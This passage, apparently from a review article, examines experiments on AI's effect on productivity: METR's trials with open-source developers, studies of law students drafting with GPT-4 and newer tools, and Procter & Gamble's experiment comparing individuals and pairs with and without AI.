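
The abstract reports larger gains for less experienced developers, but neither gap is statistically significant. If experience made no difference, gaps at least that large would still appear 21% and 13% of the time. Less experienced developers gained more on every measure of output, but this is only weak support because commits, builds and pull requests all come from the same people doing the same work.

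The difference is much clearer when staff are compared only by whether they were offered Copilot. The offer raised pull requests by 15% among newer staff and lowered them by 5% among longer-serving staff. But newer staff were also more likely to start using Copilot and to keep using it, so the gap reflects both how well the tool worked and how many people used it. Grouping people by seniority or length of service still largely avoids regression to the mean.

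### METR: experienced developers took longer with AI

The strongest evidence against a general speedup comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI models' abilities. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and the developers had worked on theirs for five years.

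The trial ran from February to June 2025, two years after GPT-4's release. Developers could use any AI tool they liked. Most used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor Pro is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files and run commands. The Claude models were among the best available at the time and much stronger than the Copilot of 2022.

Each developer listed real jobs that their project needed, mostly up to two hours long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In one job, a language tool was treating each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected to need an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it, was assigned to work without it, and fixed the fault in 24 minutes.

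Because jobs were randomized rather than people, each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers matter little. Writing the jobs down beforehand also fixes the unit of work. Becker and colleagues object to counting pull requests, as the company trials did, because a developer with AI might split the same work into more pieces. Cui and colleagues had already argued that the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company.

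The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That figure adjusts for the AI jobs happening to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. The unadjusted averages differed by 34%.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

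The researchers checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have.

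The evidence for each explanation is thin because dividing 246 jobs leaves very small groups, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. They did rule out some simpler explanations. Developers didn't cheat much, and those who worked in their usual kind of editor were also slowed down. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as the others.

Programmers who rely heavily on AI may have avoided a trial that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. The researchers also expect AI to help more on small new projects and in code the developer doesn't know. That fits the company trials, where newer staff seemed to gain most, and the BCG experiment, where AI helped people do work they had never been trained to do.

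### The gap between felt and measured speed

The developers in METR's study expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Economists and machine learning experts made even less accurate predictions, expecting AI to save 39% and 38% of the time, respectively.

The developers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell a long job from a short one, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

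Programmers can also underestimate how much an assistant helps them. In the 2022 Copilot experiment, participants guessed that the tool had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured effect. In RealHumanEval, people rated the large CodeLlama model as less helpful than the small one, though those using the large model worked faster. The large model took twice as long to reply, and more of its users complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code. Mozannar and colleagues found that people's preferences correlated with how helpful they felt a model was, but not with how quickly they finished.

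These errors all concern a comparison with how the same job would have gone without AI. Recording how long a job took is much easier. ANZ's engineers and METR's developers reported their own times, which is a smaller weakness than asking people how much time AI saved them.

### The 2026 update: developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then, developers had moved to stronger tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent, which is different from the Codex model in the first Copilot. These agents can carry out a whole task while the developer does something else. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

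| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates show a time saving, but both intervals include zero. The new recruits worked on smaller and younger projects, where Becker and colleagues had expected AI to help more, yet their estimated saving was smaller. The intervals are so wide that this difference may be due to chance.

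METR considers the new data unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 without it.

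Withholding such jobs makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, an average of 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures a saving of 5%. The missing developers probably also lower the estimate, since those most attached to AI are likely to gain the most from it. Third, some participants did not finish all the jobs they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished jobs were the long, tedious ones, the finished jobs make working without AI look faster than it was.

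For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time saving. This assumes developers know which jobs AI would speed up, and the first trial showed that they can be very wrong about its average effect. But developers who overestimate AI's benefit overall can still correctly identify the jobs where it helps most. METR also believes that the selection affected a minority of developers and jobs, which would limit the error in its estimates.

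Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, and some reported that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI.

### Faster at what?

METR has since examined how to measure what AI adds, a question that affects every trial of this kind. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, May 2026) distinguishes three measures: how much faster people do the tasks they did before AI, how much faster they do the tasks they choose now that they have it, and how much more valuable their total work becomes.

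A made-up example shows how much the three can differ. Before AI, a programmer spends a 40-hour week building four features, at ten hours each. A chart for the team would also take ten hours, so nobody makes one. AI cuts the time for a feature to eight hours and for a chart to one. The programmer now builds the four features in 32 hours and spends the last eight making eight charts. If a feature is worth 10 points and a chart 1.5, the value of the week's work rises from 40 points to 52.

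- On the old tasks, the programmer is 1.25 times as fast, because 40 hours of work now take 32.
- On the new tasks, the programmer is three times as fast, because the four features and eight charts would have taken 120 hours without AI.
- The value of the work is 1.3 times as high.

All three figures describe the same week. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* compares the shift to shoppers buying more of whatever has become cheaper. People who feel enormously faster with AI may well be right about the tasks they now do, many of which they would never have started without it. The developers in METR's trials also chose their tasks when AI was already available, so it isn't clear which of the first two measures the trials come closer to.

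Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents put their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, and value is not the same as speed. But the developers in that trial had also reported a speedup where it measured a slowdown.

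METR doubts the size of the gains its respondents reported. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew the earlier results, reported the smallest gains of any group. The researchers examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that could be checked, and the researchers concluded that both had overstated their gains.

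## Law students drafting legal documents: much faster, hardly better

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) measured how much GPT-4 helped law students in the summer of 2023 to write four documents of the kind junior lawyers produce. GPT-4 cut the students' time by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, but clearly improved the quality of only one document. Quality matters because lawyers answer for the mistakes in what they file, and they can't test a document by running it, as a programmer can with code.

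### Four assignments for a junior lawyer

The professors emailed every student at the University of Minnesota Law School, one of the top 20 in the United States, and offered $300 for up to 15 hours of work. They randomly divided the first 60 volunteers into two groups with similar grades and graduation years. Over the summer, 22 people dropped out because they couldn't finish, and the professors replaced them from a waiting list. Fifty-nine students completed the experiment.

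Everyone first trained with GPT-4, watching about two hours of video lessons and doing some short exercises. The lessons encouraged students to form their own view of a problem before asking GPT-4, paste in the relevant laws and documents, split long jobs into small pieces and check any source the model cited. The students then worked from home on four assignments, in this order:

- A complaint, which is the document that opens a lawsuit. The client was a restaurant owner who felt that the local police had treated the business unfairly. Students had up to five hours.
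- A contract of no more than two pages between a homeowner and a painter, with a limit of two hours.
- A one-page section of an employee handbook on the right to take breaks to pump breast milk, with a limit of one hour. Students had to find the relevant laws themselves.
- A memo advising a food company whether its barbecue sauce needed an allergy warning because it contained serrano peppers. Students received four court decisions to read and had up to five hours.

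One group could use GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other could use it for the handbook section and the memo. Every student therefore worked both with and without GPT-4, and on each task the group without it served as the control.

Students were asked to imagine a client concerned about cost, and to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. Everyone received the same pay regardless of time spent. The students recorded their own times, and the professors graded the documents without knowing who wrote them, how long they took or whether the student used GPT-4. One professor graded all the work on a given task, using the law school's usual scale, on which 3.0 is a B and 4.0 is an A.

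### A clear saving of time and a small gain in quality

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Change in grade, with 95% confidence interval | Average minutes, without → with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.17 (−0.03 to +0.37) | 161 → 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.24 (+0.07 to +0.41) | 70 → 48 | 32% |
| Handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.07 (−0.07 to +0.21) | 37 → 29 | 21% |
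| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 (−0.34 to +0.18) | 244 → 216 | 12% |

All four time savings are statistically significant. Someone who did all four tasks would have needed about 512 minutes without GPT-4 and 415 with it, which is 19% less time, or 23% more work per hour.

Only the contract showed a statistically significant gain in quality. The gain equals about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+, which Choi and colleagues call small. It is about 0.43 standard deviations of the control group's grades, close to the 0.41 that Noy and Zhang found for GPT-3.5 on routine business writing. But across all four tasks, grades changed by an average of only a tenth of a grade point, far from the 32% improvement among consultants designing a shoe.

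Given the confidence intervals, the complaint could have improved by more than a third of a grade point or not at all. The memo could have become slightly better or dropped a full step, from B to B−, so the experiment doesn't rule out that GPT-4 made it worse.

The design also makes the contrast between tasks less certain. If the students who used GPT-4 on the complaint and the contract happened to be slightly better at drafting, that would exaggerate the gains on those two tasks and hide gains on the handbook and the memo, where the same students were the control group. A skill difference of just 0.10 grade points between the groups would turn an equal gain of about 0.10 on both pairs of tasks into the pattern in the table. The groups' first-semester grades averaged 3.35 and 3.34, which makes this less likely, but those grades measure drafting skill only indirectly.

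The time savings come from students who had a reason to finish quickly, whereas many lawyers bill by the hour and earn more if a task takes longer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this but expect competition and client pressure to limit the effect. Students also knew when they were working without GPT-4, and some may have put less effort into those tasks. Choi and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because students spent more time on them.

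### Why the memo gained least

GPT-4 saved 29 minutes on the memo, compared with 22 on the contract and 8 on the handbook section. The percentage saved on the memo is low because it took about four hours to write.

The amount of reading the task required probably explains part of the weak result. Students had to understand four court decisions, but in summer 2023 GPT-4 returned an error message if they pasted in more than two or three pages at once. They had to enter the decisions in pieces, and several complained that this slowed them down. OpenAI removed this obstacle that November by letting users upload whole documents. The training had also told students to look through the sources themselves first.

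For the memo, students also had to judge whether decisions about other products applied to a sauce with serrano peppers, and say how confident the company could be. The contract assignment, by contrast, gave the price, paint colors and deadline, so GPT-4 mainly had to put known terms into a familiar form.

Choi and colleagues doubt two other possible explanations. All the students wrote the memo last, so they may have been too tired to use GPT-4 well. GPT-4 may instead help most with unfamiliar work, but few students had ever drafted an employee handbook, where it helped little, while most had probably seen contracts before. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the four tasks differed in length, order and subject.

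In a survey afterwards, students rated GPT-4 most helpful for the contract and least helpful for the memo, and their ranking of all four tasks matched the order of the quality gains. Choi and colleagues conclude that law firms can largely trust lawyers to know when AI is useful. This is more hopeful than the BCG result, where an afternoon with ChatGPT made consultants worse at judging what it could do. However, the students were rating tasks they had just finished, which is easier than predicting where GPT-4 will fail. The percentage time savings also followed the same order as the quality gains, so students may just have noticed which tasks GPT-4 sped up most.

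### Quality gains by skill and time savings by speed

Choi and colleagues also report that weaker students gained the most in quality. They had no separate baseline task, so they measured each student's starting skill by their grades on the two tasks they did without GPT-4. They then checked how well a grade on one task predicted a grade on another.

The results for the complaint and the contract suggest that GPT-4 pulled weak students up toward the strong ones, who gained little or nothing. Among students who wrote both without GPT-4, those who scored a full grade higher on the contract scored 0.66 higher on the complaint, on average. Among students who wrote the complaint with GPT-4, those who scored a full grade higher on an unaided task scored only 0.16 higher on the complaint. For the contract, the figure fell from 0.56 to 0.19 with GPT-4. Both drops are statistically significant. GPT-4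 did not clearly change this pattern on the handbook section and the memo, where average quality hardly changed.

This method includes the control-group comparison missing from the BCG experiment, but it measures starting skill differently in the two groups. The students who used GPT-4 on the complaint and the contract had done only the handbook and the memo without it, so the researchers had to measure their skill by their grades on those two tasks. For the control group, they used the grades on the complaint and the contract instead.

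Choi and colleagues say this assumes that performance on each task predicts performance on the others equally well. Their figures cast doubt on that. Among students who wrote both the handbook section and the memo without GPT-4, a memo grade one full grade higher went with a handbook grade only 0.01 higher, and a handbook grade one full grade higher went with a memo grade 0.29 higher. If those two grades barely predict each other, they may not predict contract drafting grades either. The link would then look weak for the AI group even if GPT-4 had helped everyone equally.

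First-semester grades would have been a better measure, because the professors had collected them for everyone before the experiment. They used the grades only to check that the groups were similar.

Grades on both documents were closer together with GPT-4, unlike the scores on BCG's shoe task. The standard deviation of contract grades was 0.56 without GPT-4 and 0.40 with it, and for the complaint it was 0.59 and 0.50. This is some evidence of an equalizing effect, and it doesn't depend on measuring starting skill. With about 30 students in each group, though, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the contract's about 8% of the time. The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published tests suggest.

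Slow and fast students saved about the same number of minutes, so fast students saved a larger percentage of their time. For example, if GPT-4 saves everyone 39 minutes on the complaint, a student who would have taken 100 minutes saves 39%, and one who would have taken 220 saves 18%. On the contract, slower students may have saved more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Choi and colleagues ranked students by grades when they studied quality and by how long they took when they studied time. Slow students aren't necessarily weak ones, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the best writers saved as much time as the worst. If they did, GPT-4 saved time for strong and weak students alike, and also improved the weaker students' documents.

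### The earlier exam study

Two of the three professors, Choi and Schwarcz, had already tested whether GPT-4 helped students on law exams. Their paper *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023) found that it helped a great deal on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. According to JD Journal's *AI’s Impact on Law Students’ Exam Performance* (2023), 48 students from an introductory American law course and an insurance law course took one exam without AI, then learned to use GPT-4 and took a second exam with it. Their multiple-choice scores were 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4.

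With GPT-4, the lowest-performing students rose by about 45 percentile points and the highest-performing fell by about 20. Percentile points are places in a ranking of 100 students, so a student who moves up 45 might go from 10th to 55th from the bottom. JD Journal incorrectly calls them percentage points.

Schwarcz suspects that strong students relied on GPT-4 too much. Once someone else has framed an issue, he told interviewers, "you sort of lose the cognitive mindset of independently assessing it." Leo Cussen's *How AI is Reshaping Legal Skills Development and Practice* also mentions the difficulty of merging GPT-4's text with one's own. With GPT-4, the students wrote clearer answers but missed more issues and engaged less with specific cases. The consultants who chose the wrong clothing brand after reading GPT-4's advice may also have relied on it too much.

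But luck could produce much of the same pattern. The professors did not randomly assign who used GPT-4, and they concede that their way of measuring the effect by skill had limitations. Suppose nobody uses AI and students' results on two exams have a correlation of 0.5. A student at the 10th percentile on the first exam would typically land near the 26th on the second, and a student at the 90th would fall to about the 74th. This regression to the mean would account for most of a 20-point fall at the top but only about a third of a 45-point rise at the bottom. The evidence that GPT-4 helped weak students is therefore better than the evidence that it hurt strong ones.

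Choi and Schwarcz also had GPT-4 take the exams alone. With simple prompts, it performed like a mediocre student. With the best prompts, which included material such as lecture notes, it beat the average student, with or without AI. They suggest that it might be better to leave people out of some tasks. Exam questions favor this approach because they contain all the facts and nobody has to answer to a client for the result.

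### Newer tools improved the quality too

In October 2024, Schwarcz and a larger team tested two newer tools with 127 students from the Minnesota and Michigan law schools. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI "reasoning model" that works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, from the legal technology company vLex. It runs on GPT-4o, writes many of the prompts itself, and retrieves laws and court decisions for the model to base its answers on (retrieval-augmented generation).

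Each student did six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The tools rotated among three randomly assigned groups. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the assignments as an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate and a persuasive letter about a ban on working for competitors. Graders scored accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. Students again recorded their own times.

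In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the March 2025 working paper on the trial, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues report that both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives most of the figures:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, on four of the six assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% | |
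| Time saved, on five of the six | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% | |
| Productivity gain | 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% | |
| Hallucinations found | 3 | 11 | 4 |

Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the memo, the complaint analysis and the motion. Vincent AI also improved the client email, and o1-preview improved the persuasive letter. Neither helped with the nondisclosure agreement.

The productivity figures are so high partly because the researchers defined productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent. Even if o1-preview's largest quality gain (28%) and largest time saving (28%) had occurred on the same assignment, the averages would imply a productivity gain of 78%, well below the reported 140%.

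The difference probably comes from calculating productivity for each student before averaging. Suppose two students each take 60 minutes without AI, while with AI one takes 15 minutes and the other 75, with no change in quality. Their average time falls by 25%. But the first student is four times as productive and the second 0.8 times, so the average gain is 140%. A few very quick students can raise the average gain in real data in the same way, so the separate figures for time and quality are easier to interpret.

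Most of the quality gain came from clarity, organization and professionalism, which together make up three fifths of the score. Only o1-preview improved the analysis, on three assignments. Neither o1-preview nor Vincent AI consistently improved accuracy. Students were more accurate with o1-preview on the complaint analysis, where they had the whole document, and less accurate with Vincent AI on one assignment. GPT-4 also made consultants' memos more persuasive when they recommended the wrong brand, so a better-presented legal document may still contain legal errors.

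### Invented cases and facts

Lawyers have a particular reason to worry about hallucinations. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited cases the model had made up, and the judge imposed a penalty.

Students in the 2024 trial produced roughly 250 documents under each condition. There was about one hallucination for every 23 documents with o1-preview, every 64 without AI, and every 85 with Vincent AI. The fair baseline for judging the AI tools is the four hallucinations in the work students did without AI.

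Retrieval probably helps, since Vincent AI could show students the sources behind its answers. But the counts are small. If o1-preview made no difference to the rate, a split as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time. The difference between three with Vincent AI and four without AI is almost no evidence of an effect. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, accordingly describes Vincent AI as about level with human researchers. The students in the trial had training and knew that professors would grade their work, so the results are little guide to how many invented cases a hurried lawyer would let through.

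### Was GPT-4's weak result a lasting limit?

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues conclude that reasoning models differ from GPT-4 "in kind" and not only in degree in how they improve legal work. The memo is the best evidence for this, since GPT-4 did not improve students' memos in 2023 and both newer tools did in 2024. But the 2024 trial had no group using GPT-4, so the team could not compare the models directly. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), describes any comparison with the 2023 experiment as exploratory because the tasks were different. The scale and some of the graders also differed, and the newer trial had twice as many students, which made it easier to detect a gain.

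Some of the improvement may have come from the material the models could use. Students produced better work with Vincent AI even though its underlying model, GPT-4o, was not a reasoning model. This supports the view that GPT-4 did poorly on the memo partly because of limits on what users could give it. In 2023 students were pasting in court decisions a few pages at a time.

The contract results don't show steady progress from GPT-4 to newer tools. GPT-4's only significant quality gain was on the painting contract, while the newer tools produced no significant gain on the nondisclosure agreement. The documents or the people drafting them could explain the difference, but one contract per trial is too few to tell.

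Choi and colleagues predicted that their results would understate what AI could do for lawyers, because better models and specialized tools were coming and their students had only a few hours of practice. The 2024 trial supports this prediction on quality, but the time savings were broadly similar in both trials.

A still later trial at Minnesota, with about 100 second- and third-year students, had similar results. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that recent tools produced better work than earlier models and improved overall performance by nearly 60%. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in the process also did better later without it. BCG's consultants, by contrast, had learned nothing measurable from working with ChatGPT. Schwarcz, who co-wrote the Minnesota study, thinks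 AI gave the students a firmer grasp of the relevant law.

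## Product developers at Procter & Gamble: one person with AI matched a team of two

The people in the experiments described so far worked alone, but large companies usually develop products in teams. In 2024, Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, let researchers test whether GPT-4 could replace some of what a colleague contributes. Several of the researchers had also run the consulting experiment at BCG. Staff working alone with AI wrote proposals about as good as those from two-person teams without AI, and about 10% better than those from people working alone without AI.

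*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 776 people. The revised version, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026 (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), includes 791, adding 15 participants who left their surveys incomplete. Both versions analyze the same 550 proposals and give the same quality figures. The published version adds an analysis of how people chose among their ideas, and its main results no longer include the time saved.

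### A day on the company's own problems

Between May and July 2024, research and development (R&D) and commercial staff joined one-day online workshops. They worked on current problems from their own business units (baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care), which supplied market data. One problem was how to get people who had never tried a certain type of product to make it part of their routine. The answer could be a new product, new packaging, a message to customers or a different way of selling in stores.

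The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist, the usual mix for early product work at P&G. The two met on Microsoft Teams, and one shared a screen and submitted the proposal. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, then picked one to develop.

The AI tool ran on GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service, except at the July workshop, where participants used GPT-4o. Results were similar across workshops, but they combine the two models, so they don't show the effect of the original GPT-4 alone. Participants with AI started with an hour of training and received a set of ready-made prompts. Only 38% used these prompts, and the rest did just as well.

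Participants had worked at P&G for more than ten years on average and had signed up to learn about AI. Those who started without AI were trained afterwards and repeated the task, but the main results use only first attempts. P&G promised to show the best proposals from each group to business unit leaders.

Twenty-two graders, all students or recent graduates of top business and engineering schools, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Each proposal received about three scores.

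### How the four groups compared

| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality gain over working alone without AI, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | | 0.24 (0.01 to 0.48) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.58) | 0.39 (0.15 to 0.63) |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Share of proposals rated in the top 10% | 5.8% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 15.1% |

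Quality gains were about 6% for pairs without AI and 10% for both individuals and pairs with AI. These gains were much smaller than the 32% at BCG, where the researchers had picked a task that GPT-4 handled well from a simple prompt.

People working alone with AI scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than pairs without it. The published standard errors imply a confidence interval from about 0.09 lower to 0.35 higher, so "matched" is a fair description, though the individuals with AI may well have done better.

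For people who already had AI, adding a teammate raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. Giving AI to pairs raised it by 0.15, which could be chance, while giving AI to people working alone raised it by 0.37. From these two gains, *The Cybernetic Teammate* roughly estimates that 40% of the solo gain came from help that pairs also benefit from, and 60% from AI taking over part of a colleague's role. The split depends on AI helping individuals more than pairs, but a gap this large between the two gains would arise by chance about 17% of the time if AI helped both equally.

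Graders also scored novelty, feasibility, impact and business potential. All except feasibility followed the same pattern as overall quality. GPT-4 therefore seems to have helped people write proposals that were more original but not clearly more feasible.

Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so graders may have rewarded length or polish. The researchers doubt this, because longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI. But those proposals averaged only about 400 words, so they are weak evidence of how graders react to 900-word ones. A better reason to doubt it is that the short initial ideas were already better with AI, before anyone developed them into full proposals.

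### Two figures for the time saved

The working paper reports that, compared with individuals without AI, individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time and pairs with AI spent 12.7% less. One Useful Thing, the newsletter of co-author Ethan Mollick, gives the saving as 12% to 16%. But the paper's regression implies savings of about 31% for individuals and 27% for pairs.

The smaller figures probably compare average minutes, which a few very long sessions can pull up. The regression uses the logarithm of time, so those sessions count for less and the result is closer to the saving for a typical person. The estimated typical time was about 25 minutes for individuals without AI, 18 for individuals with AI and 19 for pairs with AI. Pairs without AI took about as long as individuals without it.

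The time saving is less certain than the gain in quality. The timer may not have covered all the work. Participants who kept some of the AI's text wrote 18.7 prompts on average, or about one a minute if they had only 18 minutes. The researchers had also registered time as a secondary outcome, and the published version leaves it out of the main text.

A pair also uses two people's time, so someone working alone with AI needed only between a third and two fifths of the combined time of a pair without AI, depending on which figure is right, and produced a proposal of similar quality. For a manager counting both people's hours, this saving is much larger than the 16.4% in the text.

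### Pairs with AI and the very best proposals

Companies often care more about a few outstanding ideas than about the average. Of the 51 proposals rated in the top 10%, pairs with AI produced about 19, individuals with AI 12, pairs without AI 11 and individuals without AI 9. A pair with AI was 2.6 times as likely as an individual without AI to write a top proposal, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues round to about three times.

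This difference is statistically significant, but the advantage of pairs with AI over the other groups is less clear. If AI made no difference to pairs, a gap this large between pairs with and without it would still appear 19% of the time. The equivalent figure for the gap between pairs with AI and individuals with AI is 6%.

The advantage also disappears if top proposals are counted per person. The 252 people who worked in pairs with AI wrote 7.5 top proposals per 100 people, while individuals with AI wrote 7.7. A company with 100 developers could expect seven or eight top proposals either way, but it would have to read 100 proposals from individuals and only 50 from pairs. Pairs make more sense if each business problem needs one good proposal, and individuals if the company can run many attempts and is good at sorting them.

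People with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, though the proposals made with AI were better on average. METR's programmers made the opposite mistake, believing that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Better ideas, but no better choice among them

Because everyone had to come up with exactly five ideas, the researchers could separate the quality of the ideas from the skill of choosing among them. AI improved the average idea for both individuals and pairs. The gap between the best and worst of the five stayed about the same, so GPT-4 seems to have improved strong and weak ideas alike.

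People with AI were not better at choosing their best idea. Pairs without AI chose it about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for the groups with AI. Random picks would be right 20% of the time.

A made-up example shows why the AI groups still did better. Suppose a pair without AI has five ideas that deserve scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. It picks the best one half the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, so the chosen idea deserves 6.75 on average. GPT-4 raises each idea by one point, but people now pick the best one only 37% of the time, so the chosen idea deserves 7.43 on average. The gain is about 0.7 points. It would have been a full point if people had still picked the best idea half the time.

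The researchers suggest that AI may agree too readily with its users, where a colleague would object, and that people may understand ideas less well when they didn't come up with them alone. They didn't test either explanation. They also note that participants may not have used AI to make the choice, so the result shows how people with access to AI chose, not how well GPT-4 would have chosen.

In a later experiment, *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied when 148 teams of three students in China could use AI during a 40-minute product-design task. The teams spent 15 minutes looking for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review. Some could use the language model DeepSeek V3.2 only during the search, some only during selection, some throughout and some never. Experts rated the results for creativity on a scale that ran mostly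 from 1 to 7.

Teams with AI during the search scored 0.49 points higher than teams without it. AI during selection added only 0.13 points, which could be chance, and having it throughout was no better than having it only during the search. Teams with AI during the search had about 20 ideas to choose from, compared with about 4 for teams without it. Teams that got AI only at the selection stage used 29% of their requests to ask for more ideas, and submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no clear gain in quality.

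This is consistent with the P&G result that AI helped most with producing ideas. It also suggests that the P&G experiment missed part of the benefit, because its five-idea limit kept people from generating many more with GPT-4 and discarding most of them. People with AI at P&G chose ideas less well, but in China, teams with AI throughout did as well as teams that lost it before selection. The Chinese teams were students using a newer model, and there were only about 30 in each group, so the experiment could have missed a small harm from using AI during selection.

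### Did people new to product development gain more?

Some participants regularly worked on new products, while others in the same business units did so less often. One Useful Thing says that AI's effect was especially strong for the second group, and that this group did poorly without AI even in teams. The published figures support only part of this. The table shows quality in standard deviations above or below the average for people who worked alone without AI. A pair counts as regular product developers if at least one member was one.

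| | Less familiar with product development | Regular product developers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pair, no AI | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Alone with AI | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Pair with AI | 0.32 | 0.41 |

AI helped people less familiar with the work reach the level of pairs that included a regular product developer, but regular developers gained slightly more. When working alone without AI, the two groups scored almost the same, so there was no skill gap for AI to narrow. The experiment therefore does not show the equalizing effect that Noy and Zhang found.

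The main difference was that a human partner helped when one of the two people regularly developed products, but seemed to add nothing when neither did. The result for pairs without a regular developer is uncertain because there were few of them. The confidence interval for a partner's effect in those pairs runs from about 0.4 standard deviations below zero to almost 0.5 above.

### Technical and commercial staff wrote similar proposals

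Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions, such as a change to the product, while commercial staff leaned toward marketing. Graders scored how technical each proposal was from 1 to 7. Among people with AI, this difference largely disappeared.

Pairs showed a similar pattern. Without AI, their proposals tended to be either mostly technical or mostly commercial, which the researchers read as a sign that one partner often dominated. With AI, the proposals were spread more evenly around the middle. But the evidence for two clusters without AI is modest. The researchers' measure of clustering was 0.564 without AI, only slightly above the score of about 0.556 that a completely flat distribution would get, and 0.482 with AI.

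GPT-4 may have given each specialist some of the other's knowledge, or both may have received similar text from the same model. In many proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences were nearly identical to text the AI had written, and proposals written with AI resembled one another more than those written without it. The AI-assisted proposals still varied more than the answers GPT-4o gave when the researchers pasted in the problem, so people did shape the result. Participants who submitted only AI text had written almost 24 prompts on average, more than a typical consultant who pasted in the whole Kleding case and took the first answer.

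Technical and commercial proposals received similar scores, so the balance did not in itself make the proposals better. Balanced proposals might still win support from both departments more easily, but the experiment didn't measure that.

### How people felt about the work

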